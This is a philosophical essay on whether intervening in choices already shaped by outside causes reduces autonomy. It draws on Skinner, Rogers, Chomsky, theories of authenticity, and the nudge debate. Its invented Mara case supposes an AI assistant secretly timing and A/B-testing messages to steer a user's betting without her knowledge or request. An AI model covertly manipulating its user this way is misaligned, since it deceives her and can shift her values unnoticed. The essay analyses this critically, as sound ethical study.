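# Does intervening in choices that are already influenced reduce human autonomy?

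## The claim that nothing is lost when a choice was already influenced

Personal autonomy is the extent to which a person governs her choices by her own values and reasons. She may govern her choice of career closely and her snacking hardly at all. Every choice she makes also has sources she did not choose. Her genes, her parents, her income, the adverts she has seen and the company she keeps have all made some options more likely than others.

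Some people conclude that if other things had already influenced a choice, a further intervention takes away no autonomy, because the choice was never free of outside influence. People can use this no-loss claim to defend an advert, a default setting on a pension form, or an AI system that steers its user towards healthier habits.

Here, an influence is anything that changes how likely a person is to choose, believe or want something. The definition is deliberately broad and includes rain, a price rise, a good argument and a threat. An intervention is an influence that an agent or a system adds in order to change a choice. A weather warning that a council sends out to keep people at home is an intervention, but the rain itself is not. The prior influences on a choice are whatever shaped it before the intervention.

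### Skinner's version

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner made the plainest early statement of the claim. He studied operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more likely when a certain kind of consequence, a reinforcer, follows it. A hungry animal, for example, repeats whatever brought it food. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) applied this idea to schools, clinics and governments. He wrote that those who refuse to control someone "leave control not to the person himself" but to the rest of his surroundings, human and physical (reproduced in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 5*, 2021).

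Skinner supports this with cases in which control seems to be absent. A patient who solves his own problem while the therapist sits back has been helped by his environment elsewhere. A teacher who only picks the reading still makes some behaviour more likely. A child who no longer needs to be told that it is time for school now depends on clocks instead of his parents. When a hint is enough to bring out an answer, onlookers notice the hint but miss the long history of learning that made it enough. In all these cases the visible helper does less and other causes do more, but no part of the behaviour comes from something in the person that is itself uncaused.

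Skinner had made the same point eighteen years earlier in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), replying to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Rogers had warned in 1948 that a therapist who judges what a patient needs, and how far he should change, gains a subtle control over him, and that good intentions only make the control harder to notice. Rogers wanted therapists to hold back instead. Skinner answered that to hold back is "merely to leave control in other hands". He argued that a patient with a sound upbringing may well find the solution within himself, because his culture put the materials there, but a patient whom the same culture damaged may find nothing he can use.

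Skinner wrote that the task is to free people "not from control, but from certain kinds of control", and he judged the kinds by their consequences, including delayed ones. People who borrow his argument can easily omit this part. A government that runs a lottery in place of a tax, for example, collects the same money, and nobody emigrates or votes it out, because wins at unpredictable intervals keep people playing. He called a system of slavery so well designed that no one revolts "the real threat". In the 1953 book he also saw some protection in spreading control over many agencies, so that no single one could exploit people unopposed. His view therefore allows many objections to an intervention, but not the objection that it took over a choice that had been the person's own.

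The argument is persuasive partly because of the word "control". Skinner wrote of science's power to "influence, change, mold—in a word, control" behaviour (*Cumulative Record*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). Control in this sense is anything that makes a behaviour more likely, which is influence as defined above. Most people mean something stronger when they complain that somebody controls them. If others stop influencing a person, other influences remain, but it is much less obvious that if others stop controlling a person in the stronger sense, something else must take control.

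### The replies of Rogers and Chomsky

Rogers and Skinner debated this question in Chicago in September 1956, at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association, and *Science* published the exchange as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956). Both men accepted that psychologists could influence people, and Rogers granted that prior causes best explain behaviour when scientists study it. But he held that the experience of responsible choice is an equally prominent fact of life. He cited therapy as evidence, saying that clients become submissive and rigid when a therapist manipulates them, and more open and creative when the therapist declines to. Skinner replied that when the therapist gives up control, it passes "not to a 'self'" but to other forces in the client's world. The philosopher Patrick Dooley, who quotes both sides in *Kuhn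 and Psychology*, thinks they talked past each other, each treating the other's facts as mere appearances.

The appeal to experience is the weaker part of Rogers's case. A person who is steered without knowing it may feel as free as ever. In his own book, Skinner quotes Rousseau's advice to teachers that there is "no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom". So we can't tell from a person's feeling of choosing whether a hidden intervention took anything from her.

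Rogers's point about results is harder for Skinner to answer. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper from about 1955, Rogers describes an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which a plainly false majority opinion strongly swayed about a third of a group's answers. Some participants gave in on almost every item and others on hardly any. Rogers noticed that the independent participants closely resembled people who had grown up in democratic homes or had worked with accepting teachers and therapists. He admitted that he was partly speculating, and the resemblance does not prove that the homes and therapists produced the independence. If they did, then some outside causes leave a person better able to deal with later attempts to manage her and others leave her less able, even though all of them are equally causes.

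The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed B.F. Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* in the *New York Review of Books*. In the review, *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) objects that Skinner offers no evidence that the environment exerts all control. If it does, less control by a therapist means more control by something else, but without that premise the conclusion is unsupported. The objection weakens Skinner's argument more than it weakens the no-loss claim, which needs only the weaker premise that the environment influences choices. Chomsky accepts that some influence exists, since he agrees that the temperature affects how likely he is to go to the beach.

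Skinner classed persuasion as a weak form of control that works by pointing to stimuli people associate with good consequences. Chomsky replies that if this were all, an argument would keep its force after its steps were shuffled. It does not, at least with a rational listener, who attends to whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A doctor's persuasive argument that a smoker will die of lung cancer may change the smoker's behaviour as much as any reward would. Even if we grant Skinner that the argument causes what the smoker does next, it does so through the smoker's grasp of reasons. Putting the argument in the same class as a well-timed reward leaves out this feature, which is the one that people who care about autonomy were asking about.

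Chomsky also denies that limits on freedom turn autonomy into an illusion. A man who gives in to a threat is not free, but he does something quite different from a man who "obeys" Newton's laws as he falls from a tower.

### The argument in premises

Without Skinner's psychology, the argument looks like this:

1. Every choice has causes outside the person who makes it.
2. A new intervention is one more outside cause, of the same kind as the rest.
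3. So the intervention takes away no autonomy.

Premise 1 is close to undeniable. It does not require determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, because outside causes may only change how likely a choice is. Skinner himself says that an environmental condition seldom forces a response and usually just makes one more likely.

But the conclusion does not follow yet, because neither premise is about how outside causes affect autonomy. Defenders of the claim can supply the missing premise in two ways.

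Defenders of this claim can argue that outside causes leave no room for autonomy, so the person had none before the intervention and could not lose any to it. Skinner took this view. In Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, he said of a man who writes books or manages a business, "He didn't initiate anything. It's all the effect of past history on ..."

Or they can hold that a choice can be autonomous even when outside causes shape it. On this view, the person controlled her choice despite her upbringing and the adverts, and one more influence won't reduce that control. This form of the claim borrows from compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Replying to Skinner in 1972, a reviewer in Partisan Review argued similarly that even if genes and environment turned out to explain every act, free action would still differ from coerced action.

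These two forms contradict each other. In the no-autonomy form, prior influences have left her with no autonomy, while in the intact-autonomy form she still has all the autonomy that matters. Because both forms reach the same conclusion, a speaker can easily switch between them when challenged, but doing so changes his view of whether she has any autonomy.

The version of the claim that says nobody has autonomy is consistent, but it implies much more than most people who use it want. If nobody has autonomy, then blackmail doesn't take any away, and neither does slipping a drug into someone's coffee. No intervention can restore autonomy either, so people who defend an intervention this way can't also say that it rescues someone from advertisers or leaves her free to choose. They can still object to blackmail because it makes people miserable, much as Skinner objected to punishment, but neither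 they nor their opponents can ever appeal to autonomy.

In the intact-autonomy form, the step from "her autonomy survived those influences" to "it will survive this one" works only if the new influence resembles the old ones in whatever respect allowed her autonomy to survive them. Coercion shows that it may not, since a threat is also an outside cause, and compatibilists usually insist that it makes a difference. The argument therefore depends on what "of the same kind" means in premise 2. If it means only that the intervention is also a cause, the premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion. The premise assumes the conclusion if the phrase means that the intervention is no worse for autonomy than what came before. A defender needs to identify a relevant similarity and show that the intervention in question has it, and I can't see how anyone could do that for all interventions at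 once.

Both forms also overlook the ordinary possibility that the prior influences reduced her autonomy without eliminating it. A new intervention might then reduce it further, leave it unchanged or restore some of it.

### An invented case

Mara is an invented person who bets on football. Her habit owes something to her father, something to adverts and something to a betting app on her phone. She also has an AI assistant, which could do any one of four things:

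- (a) It shows Mara what she lost last year and asks her what she wants to do.
- (b) It secretly times its own messages so as to keep her off the betting app.
- (c) It secretly tests different messages on her, sees which ones work, and adapts them until she stops betting.
- (d) It does the same testing and adapting as in (c), because Mara asked it to.

Mara's father, the adverts and the app are the same in all four versions, so the unqualified no-loss claim implies that she loses no autonomy in any of them. Any difference between the versions has to come from what the assistant does: whether she knows about it, whether she asked for it, whether the assistant gives her reasons, and whether it keeps adjusting until it gets its result.

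We can't tell whether the secret timing in (b) reduced Mara's autonomy until we establish how much she had and how much she would have had without it.

1. What does autonomy require of a choice that has outside causes, and how far did Mara's betting meet that requirement before the assistant did anything?
2. With what should one compare the intervention: Mara under the pull of the app, Mara with no one trying to sway her, or Mara under some other intervention that was open to the assistant? The reply that some arrangement of her options was unavoidable anyway belongs here.
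3. Does it matter that an agent is steering her, when some of what shaped her habit had no aim at all?
4. Does the assistant only make some options likelier, or does it have the power to bring her to whichever option it is set on and to correct course when she departs from it?
5. Is its influence manipulative, that is, objectionable although it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion?
6. What does the evidence show about how people judge interventions of this sort, and about how strongly AI systems can in fact move what people choose and value?

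## What autonomy requires of a choice that has outside causes

In Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the members of a planned community may choose whatever they like, but its planners have conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. In *Educating for Autonomy*, Abdullayeva (2020) argues that these people do not fully govern themselves, because desires formed this way do not reflect who they are.

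Her diagnosis relies on a common distinction between competence and authenticity. A person has competence when she can reason about a choice and carry it out, which takes abilities such as memory, planning and self-control. She has authenticity when the values and motives behind the choice are her own. A man who was brainwashed into wanting an expensive car can still show competence by saving sensibly and comparing offers well, but he lacks authenticity because the goal isn't his own.

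An intervention can affect competence without affecting authenticity. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite an experiment in which students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments than they had with it. The experiment followed them only briefly, so it is better evidence of dependence on the tool than of a lasting loss of skill. Nothing in it suggests the students had come to care less about good feedback.

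Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy a little differently, into authenticity and agency. She defines agency as the ability to act on one's values, which includes having worthwhile options. She therefore lists lost opportunities and surveillance as threats to agency, along with the loss of decision-making skill. Some philosophers would class part of agency as freedom rather than autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines freedom as the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. The philosopher David Enoch also distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over a choice, from non-alienation, which is the choice's fit with one's deep commitments.

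Prior influences pose a problem for authenticity, since every value a person has came from somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), everyone who governs herself is subject to influences she did not authorise. A theory of autonomy must separate the influences that merely contribute to her self-government from those that make "a mockery of our authority". Philosophers have tried to draw this distinction in four main ways.

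### Endorsing the desire

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed hierarchical accounts. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order desire is about a first-order desire. For example, Mara may want to be moved by her desire to bet, or she may want not to be. On a hierarchical account, she acts autonomously when she endorses the desire she acts on.

*Becoming authentic* (Mortimer, 2025) quotes Frankfurt's best-known example, a drug addict who "hates his addiction" and tries everything to resist it, but always fails. Nobody forces him to inject, but he acts on a desire he disowns. An addict who has no objection to his addiction would count as autonomous, even if he could not resist the drug either.

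On this view, the origins of a desire and of a person's endorsement of it do not affect her autonomy. Mara's father and the adverts did not reduce her autonomy if she endorses her betting. If she bets while wishing the app did not appeal to her, she already lacked some autonomy before the assistant intervened. A new intervention reduces her autonomy if it gets her to act on a desire she disowns, and can increase it if it helps her act on the desire she prefers.

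A person can act against her own values without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe a hiring manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants down to five or six. She is committed to treating every candidate fairly, but such filters are known for worsening human biases, so she may well act against a value she still holds.

The standard difficulty is that someone could instil the endorsement too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires never guarantees autonomy, because indoctrination can produce those as well. A third-order desire to have the second-order one raises the same problem. Frankfurt later spoke of a distinct attitude of "satisfaction" in place of a further desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. This may end the regress, but a skilled indoctrinator can presumably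 produce satisfaction too.

Autonomy may not even require endorsement. A weak-willed person who takes a second slice of cake against her better judgement still seems to be the one who took it. A mother may conclude that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, yet be unable to see doing so as her own act. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgement, but it would be odd to say that something other than her made the decision.

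### How the desire arose

John Christman and Alfred Mele look at the history of the desire. In his early work, Christman asked whether the person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had paid attention to it. In his later version, as Prunkl summarises it, a desire is authentic if and only if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. Christman adds that this reflection must be free of distorting factors. Mele is concerned with values that a person cannot shed after acquiring them in a way that bypasses her capacity to assess and control what goes on in her mind.

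Philosophers in this camp have to distinguish prior influences that undermine autonomy from those that don't. Suppose Mara's father took her to matches and they argued about the odds, but she was free to lose interest. She might look back on this without wanting to disown the interest in betting it gave her. If she discovered that a betting app had targeted her with offers on evenings when she was lonely, she might feel differently about the craving those offers left behind. Her betting could then be only partly her own.

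A new intervention has to pass the same test as existing influences. Buijsman and colleagues, who favour a historical view of autonomy, suggest that, at a minimum, a person must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits her central commitments. An unnoticed shift could fail this condition even if she would have welcomed it.

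The historical accounts have a problem with circularity. They have to explain why indoctrination "perverts" a person's reasoning and education does not, but it is hard to do this without assuming that education leaves her in charge of herself, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

Childhood is also awkward for these accounts. Richard Peters, a philosopher of education whose work Abdullayeva discusses, wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He drew on psychologists who had found that giving small children reasons for rules has very little effect. Parents therefore have to train them by other means, and people acquire their earliest values without rationally assessing them. A defender of Mele can answer that this training does not bypass a capacity the child does not yet have. That is fair, but it leaves open how values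 a person never assessed become her own.

### Responding to reasons

According to John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is morally responsible for an action only if, roughly, the process that produced it allows them to recognise a range of reasons for acting otherwise and would lead them to act on at least some of those reasons. Other philosophers apply this theory to autonomy. On this view, if no such reason would make Mara skip a bet, whether rent being due or an injury to her favourite striker, she was not governing her betting, even if she warmly endorsed it.

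On this account, prior influences do not reduce her autonomy as long as they leave her responsive to reasons, and a good education makes her more responsive. A new intervention lowers her autonomy if it makes her less responsive, for example by reaching her whenever she is too tired to think, and raises it if it tells her something relevant that she did not know.

Philosophers disagree about how good a person's reasons must be for her choice to be autonomous. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) contrasts theories that allow any values the person accepts on her own with theories that require her to be able to correct her values by objective or fully reasonable ones. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) defends a view centred on genuine reasons and values. Such a view makes autonomy more demanding and makes it easier for someone else to claim to know that a person lacks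 it.

The usual objection is that a person who governs herself badly still governs herself. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. He fails to do what he had good reason to do, but he is still the author of the killing, and arguably would be even if he had been too jealous to take in any evidence of her innocence. A defender of the account can reply that a person usually means to do what she has good reason to do, so if a mistake leads her to do the opposite, she in a sense never authorised what she did. That may be true of some mistakes, but it would be strange if every serious misjudgement came from outside the self.

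A manipulator could also give someone an excellent sensitivity to reasons. According to *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Fischer and Ravizza also require a person to make the process her own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing herself as an agent and accepting that others may fairly resent or thank her for how she acts.

### Standing with other people

The relational accounts of Marina Oshana, Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar start from the observation that a person may endorse her desires and reason well, yet live under someone else's control. Oshana argues that autonomy requires real authority over one's own affairs. A wife whose husband can overrule her whenever he likes lacks this authority, even if she is content with this. Other relational philosophers emphasise self-respect and self-trust. If everyone around a woman has taught her that people like her cannot decide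 for themselves, her conclusions may not amount to a point of view of her own.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that autonomy consists partly of respect from other people, which also helps it develop. They hold that people are born with only the potential for self-determination, which matures through upbringing and practice. Some prior influences therefore make a person's autonomy possible, while others, such as systematic contempt, stunt it.

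This matters for the no-loss claim, because its defenders tend to group parents with advertisers as earlier influences on a person's choices. If a mother taught her daughter to trust her own judgement, it makes little sense to cite the mother's influence as a reason why an advertiser can't reduce the daughter's autonomy.

A relational philosopher asks what a new intervention does to the person's standing. Mara might discover that her assistant had been managing her for months and conclude that she can't be trusted with her own money. She would be betting less, but she might also lose some of the self-trust she needs for other decisions.

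Critics object that relational accounts deny autonomy to people who have accepted a restrictive life for their own reasons, such as a nun under a vow of obedience, and that this invites outsiders to overrule them in the name of autonomy. It is also unclear how essential other people are to autonomy. Depression can destroy a person's self-respect without anyone else contributing, so autonomy may depend on self-respect itself, with other people as its most common cause.

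### The missing condition

None of these philosophers thinks autonomy requires freedom from influence. They require endorsement, an acceptable history, sensitivity to reasons or a certain standing among other people, and an influenced person can have all of these. So none of the four accounts supports the no-autonomy form of the no-loss claim, namely that outside causes had left the person with no autonomy to lose.

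The claim that outside causes rule out autonomy is most plausible on the incompatibilist view, which denies that a person governs herself if events outside her control determine what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Robert Kane, Peter van Inwagen and Derk Pereboom as incompatibilists. On this view, a person in a deterministic world authorises her actions only as a figurehead signs decisions that others have made, and mind control differs from ordinary life only in making this lack of self-government easier to see.

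Even incompatibilists require only that a choice not be determined, which is a much weaker condition than that it not be influenced. An advert that raises the chance that Mara places a bet from one in five to three in five influences her a great deal without determining her choice. To conclude that she had no autonomy, one has to add that determinism is true, or that she lacks control for some other reason. Evidence that her father and the adverts influenced her doesn't establish either.

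Incompatibilists also have trouble explaining how Mara would control her attitude to her betting if nothing earlier determined it. Some reply that agents have a special power to cause things that does not reduce to one event causing another. Most philosophers find this power obscure. If Mara has to do something to use it, her doing so looks like another event that needs a cause, and if she does nothing, it is unclear why the effect comes on Tuesday rather than Monday.

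Followers of Kant instead point out that Mara cannot settle what she has reason to do by appealing to any fact, including facts about her past. She still has to make up her mind, and would have to even if determinism were true.

### A self that would have to make itself

The no-autonomy form still seems somewhat intuitive, probably because it is easy to assume, without noticing, that a value is mine only if I chose it. If so, I must have chosen it on the basis of other values, and those must have been mine too.

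Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, calls this the "ab initio requirement". In Abdullayeva's summary, an element of the self can be authentic only if it derives from another authentic element. The trouble follows in a few steps:

1. A value is authentic only if it derives from an earlier authentic one.
2. A human life has a beginning, so the chain of earlier values cannot go back for ever.
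3. The first value in the chain therefore derives from no authentic value, and is not authentic.
4. Nor is the second value, which derives from it, or the third, or any that comes later.

Under these rules, the first element can be authentic only if it makes itself authentic. Noggle replies that this would take a self that creates itself, and such a self would have to exist before it was created. The philosopher Susan Wolf, quoted in Cushing's *Self made The Limits of Pure Internalism for Moral Personhood* (2017), likewise calls literal self-creation "not just empirically, but logically, impossible".

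So if autonomy required people to have created their own selves, nobody could be autonomous, not even a child whom no one had ever tried to influence. A requirement that nobody could meet is little help in explaining what Mara lost when she encountered a betting app.

Noggle drops the first step and lets authenticity grow out of something that lacked it. A small child's mind begins as "a sort of chaotic psychological 'soup'". Over time she acquires a fairly stable set of deepest beliefs and preferences, her core attitudes, and the ability to revise her other attitudes in their light. For example, she stops believing in Father Christmas when she works out who brings the presents. Core attitudes change more rarely, usually when she feels a conflict among them, as when a believer loses faith in God because of the amount of suffering in the world. Such change follows the self's "own internal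 logic" and preserves authenticity. A brain injury or a malicious operation can produce the same new belief without preserving authenticity.

John Stuart Mill illustrates the difference. His father and Jeremy Bentham trained him from an early age in rational analysis and utilitarianism, but as a young man he came to feel that both were foreign to him and fell into depression. He later took up utilitarianism again on a basis he had found in his own experience, and this commitment answered a need of his own, even though others had first instilled the doctrine in him.

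Noggle imagines Edgar, whom a crime boss raises to be cruel, and Olivia, whose parents raise her to believe that women should serve men. Both acquire their values through ordinary methods of child-rearing, and Noggle accepts the uncomfortable consequence that these values are authentically theirs. We may be outraged at what the parents did, but they did not suppress a better Edgar or Olivia, because no other self existed yet. Using the same methods on an adult would destroy an existing self and replace it with another.

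A new intervention can affect autonomy differently from earlier outside causes, even if it is exactly the same kind of cause, because one may act on a child who has no settled values and the other on a woman who has them.

Abdullayeva agrees that nobody creates herself, but rejects the verdict on Olivia. Olivia's parents have left her with a desire to submit that she can't reason her way out of, so a submissive life is the only one open to her. It seems wrong to call that life autonomous merely because the desire was there first. Abdullayeva would call such early attitudes "non-authentic", neither hers nor alien, until Olivia can take a stand on them. This seems the better description, and it doesn't support the no-loss claim, because it means that an upbringing can leave a person with less autonomy than she might have had, not that it leaves everyone with none.

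A more practical difficulty is that selves form gradually. Mara's father began taking her to matches when she was small, and on Noggle's view he was helping to form the person she became. If the betting app reached her at thirty, it acted on someone who already had commitments. But much of what companies aim at teenagers falls between these two cases, and Noggle's distinction gives only a rough answer there.

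Other philosophers avoid the regress in different ways. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that a new value need not depend on an old one, because a person can act for the sake of a value that she doesn't yet fully have, as someone does when she takes her early steps in learning to love music. Mortimer suggests that the self is partly made up of other people, so a child can act authentically by relying on those around her. He then has to say which people belong to her self. He excludes an abusive family because the bonds are corrupted, but this again raises the question of which influences are good.

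### When the intervention supplies the approval

Defenders of the four accounts often agree. Most would say that showing Mara last year's losses does not reduce her autonomy. They disagree most sharply when an intervention changes what she approves of.

Suppose a surgeon operates on Mara in her sleep. She wakes with no desire to bet and wholeheartedly approves of having none. On a purely hierarchical account, she is now autonomous about betting, and if she had been torn about it before, the surgeon has made her more autonomous. Frankfurt was willing to accept results of this kind. On a historical account, she has lost autonomy because the operation bypassed every capacity she had for assessing the change. Mele built cases of designed agents to support this point. The surgeon could also make her pleased about the operation, so a follower of Christman can give her approval weight only if the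 operation did not produce the reflection behind it.

| Account | What the choice needs | Prior influences | Approval that a surgeon implants | Standard difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | She endorses the desire she acts on | Harmless if she endorses the result | No loss, possibly a gain | Endorsement can come from indoctrination |
| Historical (Christman, Mele) | She would not disown how the desire arose, and it did not bypass her capacities | Some harmless, some not | Loss | Good and bad histories are hard to tell apart without circularity |
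| Reasons-responsive (Fischer and Ravizza) | The process behind the choice responds to reasons and is her own | Harmless if they leave her responsive | Depends on whether she still responds to reasons and owns the process | People can govern themselves badly |
| Relational (Oshana, Mackenzie, Stoljar) | She has authority over her affairs, or self-respect and self-trust | Some necessary, some damaging | Loss of authority, though her self-respect may survive | Denies autonomy to some who accept restrictive lives |

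The purely hierarchical verdict is hard to believe because it implies that more thorough interference can reduce autonomy less. A surgeon who removed Mara's desire but left her old values in place might have reduced her autonomy, yet he could restore it by changing her values too. Endorsement is still good evidence of autonomy when an intervention has changed only what a person does, because she can still judge the change by her own values. When the intervention has changed her values, we need to know how it changed them.

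Buijsman and colleagues give a practical reason to worry more about changes to a person's values than about lost competence. A person who loses some competence may notice, and removing the AI system may be enough to restore it. Altered values are harder to detect, and a person who does discover the change has to choose between two inconsistent sets of values without a neutral standpoint.

### Losing part of what is left

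Autonomy comes in degrees on any plausible version of these accounts. A person can endorse a desire more or less fully, respond to many reasons or only a few, and trust her own judgement on some matters but not others.

So an earlier loss of autonomy doesn't rule out a further one. The intervention reduces Mara's autonomy in her betting if she has less with it than she would without it. This is impossible only if she would have none without it. Nobody can measure these amounts, and a single number wouldn't show whether she had gained competence while losing authenticity.

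On Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, the right to self-determination depends on a threshold. Adults differ in their capacities, but everyone with sufficient capacity has the full right. Someone below the threshold still has a right to take part in decisions about her own life. This gives a reason to doubt that a person with little autonomy left has less of a claim to be left alone. So Mara's weakness for betting does not by itself entitle anyone to manage her life.

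Not every loss of autonomy matters much. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a programmer who relies on an AI assistant may become less able to write code alone but not mind, because she now achieves more of what she wants. Such losses are often confined to one domain. Buijsman and colleagues think losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious, partly because these losses can add up. Each contact with an AI system might shift someone's values too slightly for her to notice, and she would then judge the next shift by values that had already changed. After a year, her values could be very different.

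## Choosing what to compare the intervention with

If an intervention reduced Mara's autonomy, it left her with less than she would have had in some other situation, called the baseline. Two people can agree about everything the assistant did and still disagree about whether it reduced her autonomy, because they use different baselines.

Suppose the chance that Mara places a bet on a typical evening is now 0.60. She is slowly getting bored with betting, so without the assistant the chance would fall to 0.50 by the summer. With the assistant, it would fall to 0.20. If she thought calmly about her betting with the facts in front of her, she would want to bet on about two evenings in ten, which is also 0.20.

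| Baseline | Chance of a bet | Gap from 0.20 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present state | 0.60 | 0.40 | Includes a drift that the assistant did not cause |
| What would have happened without the intervention | 0.50 | 0.30 | Nobody can observe it directly |
| What she would choose on reflection | 0.20 | 0 | Leaves out how she got there |
| A random arrangement | Only a trial could tell | Unknown | Random is not the same as neutral |
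| No influence at all | No figure exists | None | No such Mara could exist |

Only the baseline in the last row requires Mara to be free of influence. It is no use as a standard, because a Mara without parents, friends or a language would have no views about football. Much of the no-loss claim's appeal comes from this row. The claim's defenders correctly point out that Mara's choice was never free of influence, but they conclude that there is nothing to compare the intervention with, overlooking the other four baselines.

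The second row is the right one for working out what effect the assistant had. Using the first would credit or blame the assistant for boredom that was coming anyway. To use the random baseline, the assistant could send its messages at random times for a few months while someone recorded how often she bet. Nobody would then be steering her, though some messages would still arrive just before a match by chance.

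The gaps in the table measure how far Mara's behaviour moved. To learn what happened to her autonomy, we also need to know how she came to bet less, since a good argument or a threat could move her behaviour just as far. A defender of the assistant would be most tempted to cite the third row, where Mara ends up betting exactly as often as she wants to and so seems to have lost nothing. But a friend who stole her phone on six evenings out of ten would get the same figure by the summer, since she would bet on about half of the other four.

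### What is inevitable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known argument that some steering is unavoidable. Their book *Nudge* (2008) opens with Carolyn, who runs the food services for a large school system and knows that students tend to take the food they notice first. She can arrange the food at random, or she can arrange it to raise profits, to promote what she thinks is best for the students, or to promote what they think is best for themselves. Every arrangement will affect what they eat. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should pick one that leaves the students better off.

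They call a change like this a nudge. It alters how options appear in a way that predictably changes what people choose, without removing options or changing incentives much. They call the arranged setting choice architecture. In a passage that *Expanding the Nudge* (Grill, 2014) quotes, they write that in many situations there is "no way of avoiding nudging in some direction".

The argument also applies outside cafeterias. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, points out that people are more likely to watch a television channel numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort. Much of contract law consists of default terms that bind people unless they agree otherwise, and most people never do. He replies to critics who worry about human agency that people always exercise it within some choice architecture.

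But several different things go under the heading of "inevitable". Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate them:

- Paternalism, here steering people for their own good, is avoidable. Only two of Carolyn's four options are paternalistic.
- Nudging is avoidable too. Carolyn could move the desserts to another part of the building, and students would then have to go to some trouble to get them, so the influence would no longer be easy to resist.
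- Influence from the surroundings is inevitable, whether or not anyone gave it a thought.

Critics of nudging accept the last point. But Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, and separately Till Grüne-Yanoff, object that an environment designed to change behaviour differs morally from one that merely happens to change it. On Hausman and Welch's view, only the designer exerts power over the people who choose there. A government can't stop surroundings from influencing citizens, but it can refrain from using them for that purpose. Grüne-Yanoff calls nudges manipulative partly because "the government employs them with the intention of affecting people's choices". Other critics speak of alien control, which means being subject to another agent's power to direct one's choices as that agent sees fit.

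Grill concedes that intended nudging is often easy to avoid. A city can choose the design of a park by cost and beauty alone. A Zen garden may still lead people to meditate, but nobody picked it for that reason. He denies, however, that this makes the unplanned effect any better. A warning sign by a power station is there to change what people do, and nobody objects to it. He concludes that in places people have built, no arrangement is morally neutral, so if a change would cost nothing, leaving things as they are needs as much justification as changing them. (He allows that untouched wilderness may be special.)

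The warning sign shows that an intention to influence people isn't enough to make an influence objectionable. It doesn't show that the intention never matters, because the sign works by informing people of a danger, and many nudges provide no information. Grill's conclusion about justification still seems right, but it doesn't support the no-loss claim, because two arrangements can both need justifying while one leaves people much more autonomy than the other.

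### When the designer can predict the result

Ivanković and Moles think a version of the inevitability argument survives the critics' objection. In their example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria. She can predict roughly what her customers will eat under each layout, including if she changes nothing or shuffles the food at random. A customer recognises her layout from a magazine article and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn answers that she has to pick some layout, and that she will know the likely effect of whichever one she picks.

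Naïve Bill has spent one week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of just one layout. If he runs a cafeteria and uses that layout to influence a customer, the customer does have a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have chosen not to use it.

The contrast depends on two senses of "control". Carolyn and Bill both control the cafeteria itself, since either of them can move the food. Control over the effects on behaviour also requires knowing what moving the food will do. Bill has this second kind only while he uses his trick. Carolyn has it whatever she does, even if she does nothing. (Neither sense amounts to control as the power to bring a particular person to a chosen option and correct her course when she strays.)

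The customer then organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put up almost the same layout. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, arrives, sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles find no moral difference between James keeping the layout and Carolyn creating it. They conclude that when a designer can reliably predict the effects of the available arrangements, including the existing one, it matters little whether she changes the existing one, because she is responsible for which arrangement she picks and not for the fact that she picks one.

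They require only a fairly modest level of reliability in prediction. Carolyn needs a decent record of foreseeing which option a layout will promote most and which it will hinder most, though she may sometimes be wrong. In a town of meat eaters, for instance, she puts a vegan dish in the second most prominent spot because customers would notice the steering and resist it if the dish were in the first. A prison warden who has only red and green paint can meet the condition without general expertise if he has good evidence that red rouses prisoners and green calms them. Someone who can foresee the effects of only some of the options doesn't meet it. The predictions are about groups, not individuals. A casino can expect most gamblers to leave poorer without knowing whether a given woman will pull the lever.

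One objection is that Carolyn intends the effect and James only foresees it. Ivanković and Moles reply that this difference shrinks when the effect is nearly certain. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm as if it were intended, but they note that participants usually did not judge foreseen benefits that way. Since nudges typically aim at benefits, the experiments give limited support to their reply.

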